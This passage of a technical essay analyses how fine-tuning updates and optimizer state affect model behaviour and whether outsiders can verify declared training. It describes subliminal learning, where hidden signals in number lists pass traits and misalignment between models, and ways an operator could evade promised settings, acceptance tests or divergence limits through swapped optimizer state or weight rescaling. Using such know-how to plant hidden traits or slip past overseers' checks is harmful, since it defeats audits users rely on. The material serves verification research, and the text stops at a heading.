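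The reset has to include Adam's step counter. If the operator clears the averages but leaves the counter at a high number, Adam no longer corrects for the averages starting at zero. The first step is then about $3.2\eta$ instead of $\eta$, and under a steady gradient the steps grow to about $6.6\eta$. Even a proper reset has a drawback, because Adam's first step is full-sized even for weights whose gradient is mostly noise. An operator can reduce this effect by starting with a lower learning rate, which is allowed if the promise sets only upper limits.

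If the operator wants to keep the averages between updates, its commitment has to specify the state from which each update starts. The operator should publish a hash of the weights, averages and step counter together at the end of each update, start the next one from exactly that state, and confirm that the software has loaded it. Otherwise it could train a side copy on undeclared data and load only the copy's averages into the official run. The record for the next update would list every batch correctly, and a test before the first step would find nothing. Xu's experiment swapped the first moment in this way, although the first moment alone did not produce the whole effect.

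Adam's steps can also exceed their usual cap of about $7.3\eta$ if its two averages are loaded from different runs, because the cap holds only if both come from the same sequence of gradients. A first moment of 1 from one run and a second moment of 0.0001 from another would move a weight by about $90\eta$ on the next step, even if the new gradient were zero.

Recording only one of the averages would be unsafe, because the first moment mattered in Xu's experiments, the second mattered in Takahashi's, and nobody has established which would matter for a given product. Most operators would find a promise to reset the averages easier to keep. An operator that updates its model every few steps has the strongest reason to keep the averages, because it would otherwise restart Adam constantly. But old averages also have the most influence on that operator's updates.

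## How curvature changes the effect of a fixed learning rate

Suppose an operator uses plain SGD, starts from the published weights and keeps to its promised learning rate of 0.1. How far the model moves still depends on the curvature of the loss, which is 1 for A and 5 for B in the one-weight example.

### When a step overshoots

A loss of the form $\tfrac12 a(w-w^*)^2$ has its lowest point at $w^*$ and the same curvature $a$ everywhere. Its gradient is $a(w-w^*)$, so one step of gradient descent gives

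$$w_{t+1}-w^* = (1-\eta a)(w_t-w^*).$$

Each step multiplies the error, the distance from the lowest point, by $1-\eta a$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$0<\eta<\frac{2}{a}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the curvature decides what happens:

| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of the error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (example A) | 0.9 | 0.35 |
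| 5 (example B) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 58 |

On B the error halves at each step. If B had a curvature of 25, and the operator kept the learning rate fixed as promised, the error would instead grow by half and change sign at each step.

A network's loss has a curvature in every direction in parameter space. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a loss that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. At a learning rate of 0.09, the error shrinks in both directions. At 0.11, it still shrinks in the direction with curvature 1 but grows by 20% per step in the direction with curvature 20. The largest curvature, which they call the sharpness $S$, therefore limits the learning rate $\eta$ to $\eta<2/S$.

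Directions with little curvature have the opposite problem, which is that progress along them is slow. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) reports that on problems where Adam stops making progress, the largest curvature is still 100,000 to a million times the smallest, even after Adam rescales the gradients. At a ratio of 100,000, gradient descent at the highest stable rate would need about 35,000 steps to halve the error in the flattest direction.

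The first of the two momentum rules given earlier raises the limit on the learning rate to $(2+2\mu)/S$. With $\mu=0.9$ this is $3.8/S$, so the example with curvature 25 would converge.

### Training at the edge of stability

Measuring the sharpness $S$ once is not enough to choose a learning rate that stays safely below $2/S$, because the sharpness changes during training. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained small image networks by gradient descent, using the full dataset at every step so that batch choice added no randomness. The sharpness usually rose until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovered there.

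In one run at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness limit was 200. Once the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The loss then kept falling, but unevenly. The researchers named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate in another run, the sharpness immediately started rising towards its new, higher limit.

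A learning rate low enough to avoid the edge may be impractical. When Cohen and colleagues simulated infinitely small steps for a VGG image network, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The highest stable learning rate, which is 2 divided by the sharpness, therefore fell from about 0.3 to 0.0009.

An example with two weights, $x$ and $c$, shows what prevents a breakdown. The loss is $\tfrac12 cx^2$, so the curvature in the direction of $x$ is $c$. The gradient for $c$ is $\tfrac12x^2$, which is positive whether $x$ is positive or negative, so every swing in $x$ lowers the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the swings grow when $c$ is above 20. If training starts at $x=1$ and $c=21$, the swings grow to 1.82 over ten steps and the loss triples, but $c$ falls to 19.92, so the swings shrink from then on.

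In a real network, the rest of the loss tends to push the sharpness back up, and the cycle repeats. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average out the swings and describe the smooth path that remains, the central flow. With one direction at the edge, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

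Here $L$ is the loss and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings, which is exactly large enough to keep $S$ from rising above $2/\eta$. Below the edge, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the learning rate affects only how fast the weights travel along the path. At the edge, the learning rate also determines which regions the weights can enter, because a lower rate permits a higher sharpness.

This matters if a developer promises to cap the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Two stable runs on the full dataset with the same sum should end in nearly the same place. At the edge of stability, a run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps can move into sharper regions where the run with the larger learning rate cannot stay, so the same sum can lead to a different model.

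The central flow closely tracked real training in six kinds of small network, but it becomes less accurate at high learning rates. Its derivation is informal and assumes that each step uses the full dataset and no momentum.

### Step sizes that hardly depend on the learning rate

Adam divides each weight's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat s}$, which rescales the curvature too. For a single weight, the curvature that matters is $a/\sqrt{\hat s}$. According to *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), the limit for this rescaled curvature is

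$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

or $38/\eta$ with $\beta_1=0.9$, if the scaling changes slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 380. A weight with curvature 5 is far below it when its recent gradients have been around 5, because the rescaled curvature is then 1. When they have been around 0.01, the rescaled curvature is 500 and the weight is unstable, although the loss surface is the same. Gradients shrink as a weight nears a low point, so Adam can reach the edge just by making progress. In a one-dimensional test, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that crossing the limit accurately predicted sudden jumps in the loss.

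The swings then enlarge the gradients, which raises $\hat s$ and shortens the steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues work out where this settles for a simplified optimizer with no momentum and one running average $\nu$ of the squared gradient norm. At the edge, the number that multiplies the gradient is on average

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt\nu} = \frac{2}{S(w)}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\eta$. If the operator raises the learning rate, the swings grow, $\nu$ grows with them, and the multiplier at any given point stays the same. The learning rate still matters indirectly, since a higher one steers the run more strongly towards regions of low sharpness, where the multiplier is larger. For Adam without momentum, which keeps a separate average for each weight, they find that the multipliers are independent of the learning rate only when it is large.

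Adam always limits how far a weight can move in one step. Below that limit, the curvature may determine the multiplier more than the fixed learning rate does.

### Measurements in language models

Until recently, nearly all this evidence came from small networks, because measuring curvature takes so much computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a measure that needs less computation. They search for the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

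Researchers applied a measure of sharpness to published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights. After an early drop, the measure rose through the rest of pretraining and the shorter stage that followed. Theory predicts a rise because the developers were lowering the learning rate for most of that time. A learning rate that suited an early checkpoint may therefore overshoot at a later one.

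In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. In one example, the simulated weights stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but grew without bound at 1.2 times. Many checkpoints were similarly close to the stability limit. Training did not stay near the limit when the batch was small enough or the learning rate low enough, and after a large cut in the learning rate it did not return there for the rest of the run. Runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04 were at about ten times the estimated limit on average, yet they still finished, with a higher loss.

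Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout, meaning directions in which the loss bends downwards. In those directions, $1-\eta a$ exceeds 1 at every positive learning rate, so the quadratic approximation predicts divergence. They had to cancel this effect in the simulations before they could find the limits above, yet real training stayed stable. The stability condition is therefore useful for warning about large steps, but it predicts a network's actual behaviour poorly.

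These results are for AdamW. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes up the same subject for Muon.

### Why large weights turn less

The size of the weights can also change what a learning rate does. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a signal by its own overall size. If a group of weights $w$ feeds straight into such a layer, doubling all of them doubles the signal, and the division cancels the doubling. The loss then depends only on the direction of $w$:

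$$L(cw) = L(w) \quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives $\nabla L(cw) = \nabla L(w)/c$, so weights that are $c$ times larger have a gradient $c$ times smaller. Write $u$ for the vector of length 1 that points the same way as $w$. A step of plain SGD has length $\eta\|\nabla L(u)\|/\|w\|$ and is perpendicular to $w$, because moving along $w$ changes nothing. It turns the weights by an angle of roughly its length divided by $\|w\|$:

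$$\text{angle} \approx \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\,\|\nabla L(u)\| .$$

The quantity $\eta/\|w\|^2$ is the effective learning rate. For example, if two weights are at $(1, 0)$ with gradient $(0, 1)$, a step with learning rate 0.1 moves them to $(1, -0.1)$, which turns the weight vector by 5.7 degrees. At $(10, 0)$ the model gives the same outputs, but the gradient is $(0, 0.1)$, so the step moves the weights to $(10, -0.01)$ and turns the vector by 0.057 degrees, about a hundredth as much.

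The effective rate also changes during a run. Each perpendicular step makes the weight vector slightly longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, so without weight decay the effective rate falls even if $\eta$ is constant. Weight decay shortens the vector, which raises the rate. An operator that commits to a learning rate but may change the weight decay can therefore still alter how fast these weights learn.

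The dependence is weaker under Adam. When its running averages are fresh, the size of Adam's step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so weights ten times larger change direction about a tenth as much. The argument covers only weights whose whole output goes through normalisation, and these are a minority in a typical language model. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) derives the same squared dependence for pairs of weight matrices in a transformer that an operator can rescale against each other without changing any output.

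### From displacement to behaviour

The same displacement can change a model's outputs a great deal or hardly at all. Fisher information measures the difference. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to some prompt, and move the weights a distance $d$ in a fixed direction. The Fisher information in that direction is

$$F = \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial d}\right)^2,$$

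with the derivative taken at $d=0$. It is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the model's own responses change as the weights move.

For small displacements, $F$ determines the KL divergence $D$ between the old model and the new one. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

$$D \approx -d\sum_y p\,\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial d} \;-\; \frac{d^2}{2}\sum_y p\,\frac{\partial^2 \ln p}{\partial d^2}.$$

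The first sum equals $\sum_y \partial p/\partial d$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. For the same reason the second sum equals $-F$. Hence

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,d^2F .$$

A displacement of 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.05 in a direction where $F$ is 1,000, and 0.00000005 in a direction where $F$ is 0.001. If the model can only refuse or answer, and refuses with probability $q$, the definition reduces to $F=(\partial q/\partial d)^2/\big(q(1-q)\big)$. For $q=0.9$, the same displacement changes the refusal rate by about 9.5 percentage points in the first direction and about 0.01 percentage points in the second.

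The usual loss for a language model is the negative log-probability of the training answer. If the training answers were sampled from the model itself, the average curvature of that loss would equal the Fisher information $F$, by the step that turned the second sum into $-F$. For other answers, the average curvature can differ from $F$, so measuring sharpness on the training data cannot replace measuring how the outputs change.

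The formula may also explain why Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than the change in weights did. Ordinary distance counts weight changes in every direction equally, while KL divergence counts them more heavily in directions where the outputs are more sensitive to them.

An operator could use the formula to convert a cap on displacement into a limit on how much outputs change. Keeping the divergence on a prompt below 0.02 would limit any change in the refusal rate to 10 percentage points. With a displacement cap of 0.01, $F$ would have to stay below 400 in every direction to achieve this. But $F$ differs between prompts and changes as the weights move, so the operator would have to keep measuring it.

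### Would a very small learning rate be enough?

Choosing a learning rate far below any plausible limit removes the instability. Even with a curvature of 25, B's error shrinks at every step once the rate is below 0.08, and the language-model runs left the edge of stability after a large enough cut in the rate. A deployed model that gets a few hundred small steps per update may never come near that edge.

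A lower learning rate also makes data order matter less, but it slows learning. The earlier comparison of schedules showed that an operator who adds steps to compensate also needs well-mixed data.

However much the operator reduces the learning rate, the two datasets still move the weight in opposite directions. If the operator cuts the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 but takes 200 steps instead of two, the weight also moves almost as far as before. Training on A alone takes it from 0 to 0.18 instead of 0.19, and training on B alone takes it to −0.63 instead of −0.75.

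The largest learning rate that avoids harm depends on the training data. Kalra and colleagues calculated updates to OLMo-2 from mixtures of mathematics and general web text, and looked for the smallest learning rate at which one such step would raise the loss on other material. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the limit for general text was about a tenth of the limit for the other tasks they checked. Adding general text raised that limit, and a mixture with about 70% general text allowed the largest step without harming any task.

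They then trained the model on a billion tokens at various learning rates and mixtures. Mathematics test scores were usually best at high learning rates with little general text, but these settings lowered general knowledge test scores. The best compromise was a rate of 0.00003 with about 60% general text, close to the prediction. An operator paid for better mathematics has a reason to exceed the limit that protects the model's other abilities.

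For some data the limit is zero, meaning that every positive learning rate raises the loss on old material. A small enough SGD step changes that loss by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$, where the two gradients come from the old and the new data. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the old loss rises. In the one-weight example, the gradients at the start are −1 for A and 5 for B, so a small first step on B raises the loss on A by about $5\eta$.

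Some directions remain more sensitive than others even at a low learning rate. At a fixed number of steps, halving the rate roughly halves the displacement and cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so a low enough rate will always keep the divergence below a given limit. But to keep it below 0.02, the weights can move only 0.006 in a direction where $F$ is 1,000, compared with 0.6 where $F$ is 0.1. Someone who knows only the learning rate and the number of steps cannot tell which of these limits applies.

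## How the starting checkpoint changes what the same update does

The effect of a training step depends on the model's current weights, so the same data, order, hyperparameters and optimizer can produce a different result from a different checkpoint. For instance, one SGD step on example A at a learning rate of 0.1 moves a weight of 0 up to 0.1 and a weight of 2 down to 1.9. The loss on A is 0.5 at both starting weights, so measuring it alone would not distinguish the two checkpoints. But the step raises the loss on example B from 2.5 to about 3.03 in the first case and lowers it from 22.5 to about 21.03 in the second.

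Testing on B as well would have separated the two. For some pairs of checkpoints, no test of the outputs can.

### Identical outputs, different training

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output depends only on their product, $f=ab$. The training loss is $L=\tfrac12f^2$, which is lowest at $f=0$. The checkpoints $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both have $f=1$, so they give the same output for every input. Their gradients are different, because

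$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = fb, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = fa .$$

One step at a learning rate of 0.01 gives these results, with Adam starting from fresh averages:

| Start | Gradient | Weights after SGD | $f$ after SGD | Weights after Adam | $f$ after Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.9801 | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.9801 |
| (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) | (9.999, 0) | 0 | (9.99, 0.09) | 0.8991 |
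| (100, 0.01) | (0.01, 100) | (99.9999, −0.99) | −99.0 | (99.99, 0) | 0 |

The three models start with identical outputs, but the curvature of the loss with respect to $b$ is $a^2$, which is 1 for the first, 100 for the second and 10,000 for the third. Plain SGD takes the first model 2% of the way to $f=0$ and the second all the way. It overshoots so far with the third that the loss rises from 0.5 to about 4,900. Adam limits each weight's step, which narrows these differences but does not remove them.

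Kim uses the same two-weight model in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* to introduce a result about transformers. A transformer works out how much each word should draw on the others by multiplying a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight leaves the product unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. Several other pairs of matrices in a transformer can be rescaled in the same way.

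Training does not respect the exchange. As with weights that feed into a normalisation layer, a matrix that is $c$ times larger has a gradient $c$ times smaller. To keep matching the original model, its update would have to be $c$ times larger. A rule $\Psi$ that turns a matrix's own gradients $g$ into an update would therefore need the property

$$\Psi(g/c) = c\,\Psi(g) \quad\text{for every } c>0 .$$

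Suppose two models compute the same function, but a weight in the second is twice as large and its gradient is half as large. The models stay equivalent only if the second takes a step twice as large on that weight. With the same learning rate, SGD and momentum take a step half as large, and Adam takes a step of about the same size. Kim proves that no standard optimizer keeps the two models equivalent when they share a learning rate. With AdamW, the operator would have to multiply each weight's learning rate by the factor that rescaled the weight, and divide its weight decay and $\epsilon$ by that factor.

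To measure the effect, Kim trained a language model with 123.8 million weights for 10,000 steps, reset its optimizer and trained four copies for another 5,000 steps. Kim left one copy unaltered and rescaled the matrix pairs in the other three, using larger factors in later layers. The rescaling changed the loss at the restart by less than 0.0001. In two of the rescaled copies, a repair procedure brought the norms of each pair back towards equality at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards. Final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) averaged 20.84 over seven seeds for the unaltered copy and 24.62 for the rescaled copy without repair. Both repaired copies finished at 20.85.

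Kim chose the rescaling to create a large imbalance, which ordinary training may not produce. In a 101-million-weight model that had not been rescaled, the repair made almost no difference. But imbalances can arise without intervention, as in Pythia 410M, where the query and key norms came to differ by a factor of up to about six during pretraining. Kim also fine-tuned the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 from the released checkpoint and from a rescaled copy. Balancing both before training made the two runs identical. Without balancing, the rescaled copy's most likely next token differed from that of the balanced runs at 7.3% of positions after 200 updates.

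Rescaling takes no training steps, so it does not break a promise about the learning rate and step budget. An acceptance test or a limit on KL divergence would not detect it either, since the outputs stay the same. Resetting the optimizer does not help, because all four copies in the main experiment started with a reset optimizer. Rescaling does change a hash of the weights, because the hash depends on the stored numbers rather than the outputs.

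### Equal test scores, unequal losses of refusal

Operators will more often compare checkpoints that merely get similar test scores. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, deliberately created such checkpoints. They started from an early pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, taken after 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, discussion of values and AI governance, safety text, mathematics, or machine-written educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

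All six copies then had the same further training. They first learned to follow instructions from 100,000 examples, including some that taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then trained on 60,000 pairs of responses using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better response in each pair. These pairs rewarded helpfulness rather than safety.

After the instruction training, the copy that had ended pretraining on web pages and the copy that had ended on safety text were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. The safety-text copy refused no more often than the other. Preference training then reduced refusals in both, by these numbers of percentage points (averages over three seeds):

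| Set of harmful requests | Web pages last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning that taught the copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in one and 6.1 in the other. Cutting the learning rate for preference training by 60% helped both copies keep more of their refusals but did not remove the gap.

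The protection depended on the safety text coming last. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same filtered web pages and the same safety text, in opposite orders. Preference training then lowered refusals on the three tests by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points in the copy that saw the safety text last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the copy that saw it first.

The content also mattered, but a reviewer could not easily have guessed how. The text about values and AI governance contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, but it gave almost no protection overall, while educational material gave some.

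These results come only from models with about a billion weights, and the effect faded as the last batch of text became a smaller share of pretraining. When the safety text equaled 1% of the preceding tokens, it preserved 9.1 points of refusal. At 0.1% it preserved 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds, and at 0.0125%, after about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, it preserved about 0.5. After that much pretraining, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, far more than a routine update is likely to use. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate model used to judge whether responses were harmful showed at most a weak difference between the two copies, so the protected copy was not clearly safer. It was also about 0.9 points less capable before preference training, so the two copies were closely but not perfectly matched.

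Two checkpoints with about the same scores can't be assumed to be interchangeable. In speech models, the starting checkpoint can determine whether a fine-tuning recipe works at all. In *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine published models on tasks such as recognizing who is speaking. Two of the models had the same architecture and 317 million weights but had learned from different recordings. When the whole network was trained with identical settings, one model identified speakers with 41.6% accuracy and the other with 90.7%. Freezing the early layers raised the first to 82.9% and slightly lowered the second. Each figure comes from one run, but when the researchers repeated the whole-network recipe on three smaller models, accuracy on this task varied by less than 5 points between seeds. Results varied much more with other recipes,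 where a new seed could turn a complete failure into a good result.

### Checkpoints with a long history of training

The amount of earlier training can matter as well as its content. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that pretraining a model for longer can eventually make it adapt worse, which it calls catastrophic overtraining. The evidence covers pretrained models of several sizes and architectures, and includes simple perturbations of the weights as well as fine-tuning. On this account, the same change in the weights does more harm to a heavily trained model.

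The theory in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* suggests that gentler settings will not always protect an overtrained model. The damage should be worst when the new task is unlike the pretraining data, and it may then be unavoidable even with regularization, which limits how far the weights move. The paper leaves open how much the severity depends on the optimizer, data and objective used in pretraining, so an operator cannot work out how fragile a model is from its number of training tokens alone.

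A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things after earlier training. In an extreme example, a single unit outputs $w$ when $w$ is positive and 0 otherwise, as in many real networks, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and 1. Checkpoints at $w=0.01$ and $w=-0.5$ produce nearly the same outputs, 0.01 and 0. After 100 SGD steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight is almost exactly 1. The second is still −0.5, because small changes to it do not affect the output, so its gradient is zero.

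In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues described how neural networks can become less able to learn as training continues. Lu and colleagues cite the paper among their evidence that a network's training history affects how readily it can change. It was unclear whether large language models trained on ordinary text would also lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights do, at least on a series of multilingual tasks. After enough training, models of every size did worse on a Vietnamese task held back to measure how well they could still learn. Larger models trained for longer before declining, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights. Plasticity also fell when the mix of languages stayed constant, so sudden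 changes in the data are not the only cause.

Composer 2 has over 3,000 times as many weights as the largest of these models, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. If it does, and an operator keeps its promised settings, later versions will learn less from the same update. The operator will then have a good reason to ask for a higher learning rate, but its customers, having tested an early checkpoint, will have no evidence of how that rate affects a later one.

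### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

Some datasets that seem to contain nothing worth learning still change how certain models behave. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists containing only numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists came to favour owls as well. They call this subliminal learning, and found that broad misalignment could spread in the same way. Xu's experiments on optimizer state relied on subliminal learning.

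Cloud and colleagues support their findings with a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. A simplified version takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher's training moves the shared starting weights by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on some unrelated inputs change with each weight, so that the teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, its first SGD step is

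$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\mathsf T}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, for any inputs. If $\delta$ was one small gradient step on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged.

A shared start matters because both models then have the same $J$. Consider a network with one trainable weight $w$, a task output $pw$ and an auxiliary output $qw$, where $p$ and $q$ are random numbers that stay fixed. With $p=q=1$, the teacher trains $w$ from 0 to 1 to make its task output 1, which makes its auxiliary output 1 too. A student with the same $p$ and $q$ trains only to match the auxiliary output. It also reaches $w=1$, so its task output becomes 1 even though it never trained on the task. A student with $p=1$ but $q=-1$ must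 reach $w=-1$ to match the teacher's auxiliary output, so its task output becomes −1.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a larger version of this setup. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits, and the student copied only the teacher's auxiliary outputs on random noise. The student could then recognize digits far better than chance, but only if it shared the teacher's starting weights. They also point out that the usual theory assumes the teacher takes a single step, while real teachers take many.

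### Do teacher and student need the same start?

The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient under its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether language models need one. For some time the evidence suggested that they do. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with independent starting weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a reason in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. They proposed that the vector's effect on numbers is arbitrary and specific to one model, so there is no reason to expect those numbers to be connected with cats in another model.

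Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also argue that the effect depends on accidental connections. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. The result fits their explanation but is only indirect evidence that a shared start is necessary, because they never gave the teacher and student different starts.

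Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting checkpoint in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found that a teacher's preference could transfer to a student that did not share its starting checkpoint. They used small Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with about a billion. Each student learned from number lists written by a teacher that preferred a particular animal, and control students learned from lists written by a model without that preference. The percentages in the table are the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The gains are the median increase in that probability among those students, in percentage points. "Data" refers to the order of the pretraining data for Pythia and to the choice of text for OLMo.

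| Teacher and student have | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| The same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, the same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different starting weights and data | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would very rarely produce so many students above every control, which is good evidence that transfer does not require a shared start. However, transfer was much weaker between different models, and the strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability. These results do not contradict the theorem, which covers only models with a shared start.

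Part of the signal may also be less specific to one model than earlier explanations assumed. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within a single model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. How much a student can learn from frequencies alone therefore seems to vary between models.

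Tang and colleagues report more transfer between different models when the student learns from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities, with a preference for bears passing in 26 of 30 pairs. This is weaker evidence of a hidden signal because the list includes probabilities for animal names. When the researchers restricted training to the teacher's most likely words, excluding animal names, almost nothing passed from Pythia's 160-million-weight model to its 410-million-weight model.

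Their other experiments varied only the checkpoint. They took 13 checkpoints from the second half of one model's pretraining and tried each as a teacher for each of the others. A late teacher's number lists generally affected later students more than earlier ones. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students. An operator could therefore train an early checkpoint on a dataset, find almost no effect, and then get a strong new preference by training a later checkpoint of the same model on the same data with the same settings. The trend conflicts with the idea that long training makes models adapt worse, although an animal preference is a very narrow thing to learn.

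### The disagreement about Adam

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's step separately. Blank and colleagues tested three language models with seven or eight billion weights and found that students trained with Adam and LoRA picked up the preference. Training with plain SGD did not transfer it, even when students fitted the number lists about equally well, and neither did training all the weights instead of using LoRA.

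Blank and colleagues trace the failure of SGD to a small share of LoRA's weights with very large gradients. Under SGD, these weights dominate each update and mask a weak but consistent push towards the teacher's preference, while Adam shrinks their steps. To check this, they ran Adam for one pass and froze the scale it had found for each weight. When they used those scales with SGD, the preference transferred.

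Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain SGD in Pythia-160M, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needed. They cite two other groups that found SGD works at a suitable learning rate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), by one of those groups, attributes the effect to LoRA. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they also got transfer when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce another group's success with SGD using that group's setup.

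The Pythia results refute the claim that subliminal learning always needs an adaptive optimizer or LoRA. They don't show whether instruction-tuned models fifty times larger can learn this way under SGD at any practical learning rate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so experiments on its models cannot settle this question. For now, an operator cannot rely on the choice of optimizer to keep a model from learning a hidden preference, and a test with one optimizer is poor evidence about another.

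### Identifying a checkpoint

A published hash identifies the starting weights, but nobody can predict from it how the checkpoint will respond to training. The copies that Lu and colleagues trained would have had different hashes and scored nearly the same, but their training history was the only clue to which would lose more of its refusals. They recommend reporting what a model was last trained on alongside its scores. The amount of that training matters too, because the effect was smaller when it made up a smaller share of the total. If another model wrote some of the data, the operator should record which one and how it is related to the model in training. An operator that uses one version of its model to write training data for another creates the conditions under which subliminal learning has been strongest.

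Developers can make honest mistakes when they describe how a model was trained. Tang and colleagues planned to use a published set of Pythia models that were supposed to have different random starting weights. They checked and found that the starting weights were the same, so they had to train new models for the comparison. Others can catch such mistakes if developers publish a hash of the weights at the start and end of every training stage.

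Testers could learn more than a checkpoint's scores show by giving a copy a short, standard course of preference training and measuring its refusals again. That would have revealed the difference between the web-text and safety-text copies before either went into service. One such trial would not show the effect of every later update, since the web-text copy lost 32.2 points of refusal in preference training and 16.9 when it learned arithmetic.

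## Whether an outsider can check what was run

Hashes can identify the checkpoints before and after an update, but someone has to repeat at least part of the declared training to confirm that it leads from one to the other. Jia and colleagues allow the repeated result to differ from the original within a tolerance, which must be large enough for honest operators to pass but small enough for dishonest ones to fail. How much an outsider can check therefore depends on how much the results of honest repetitions vary.

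### Why honest repetitions differ

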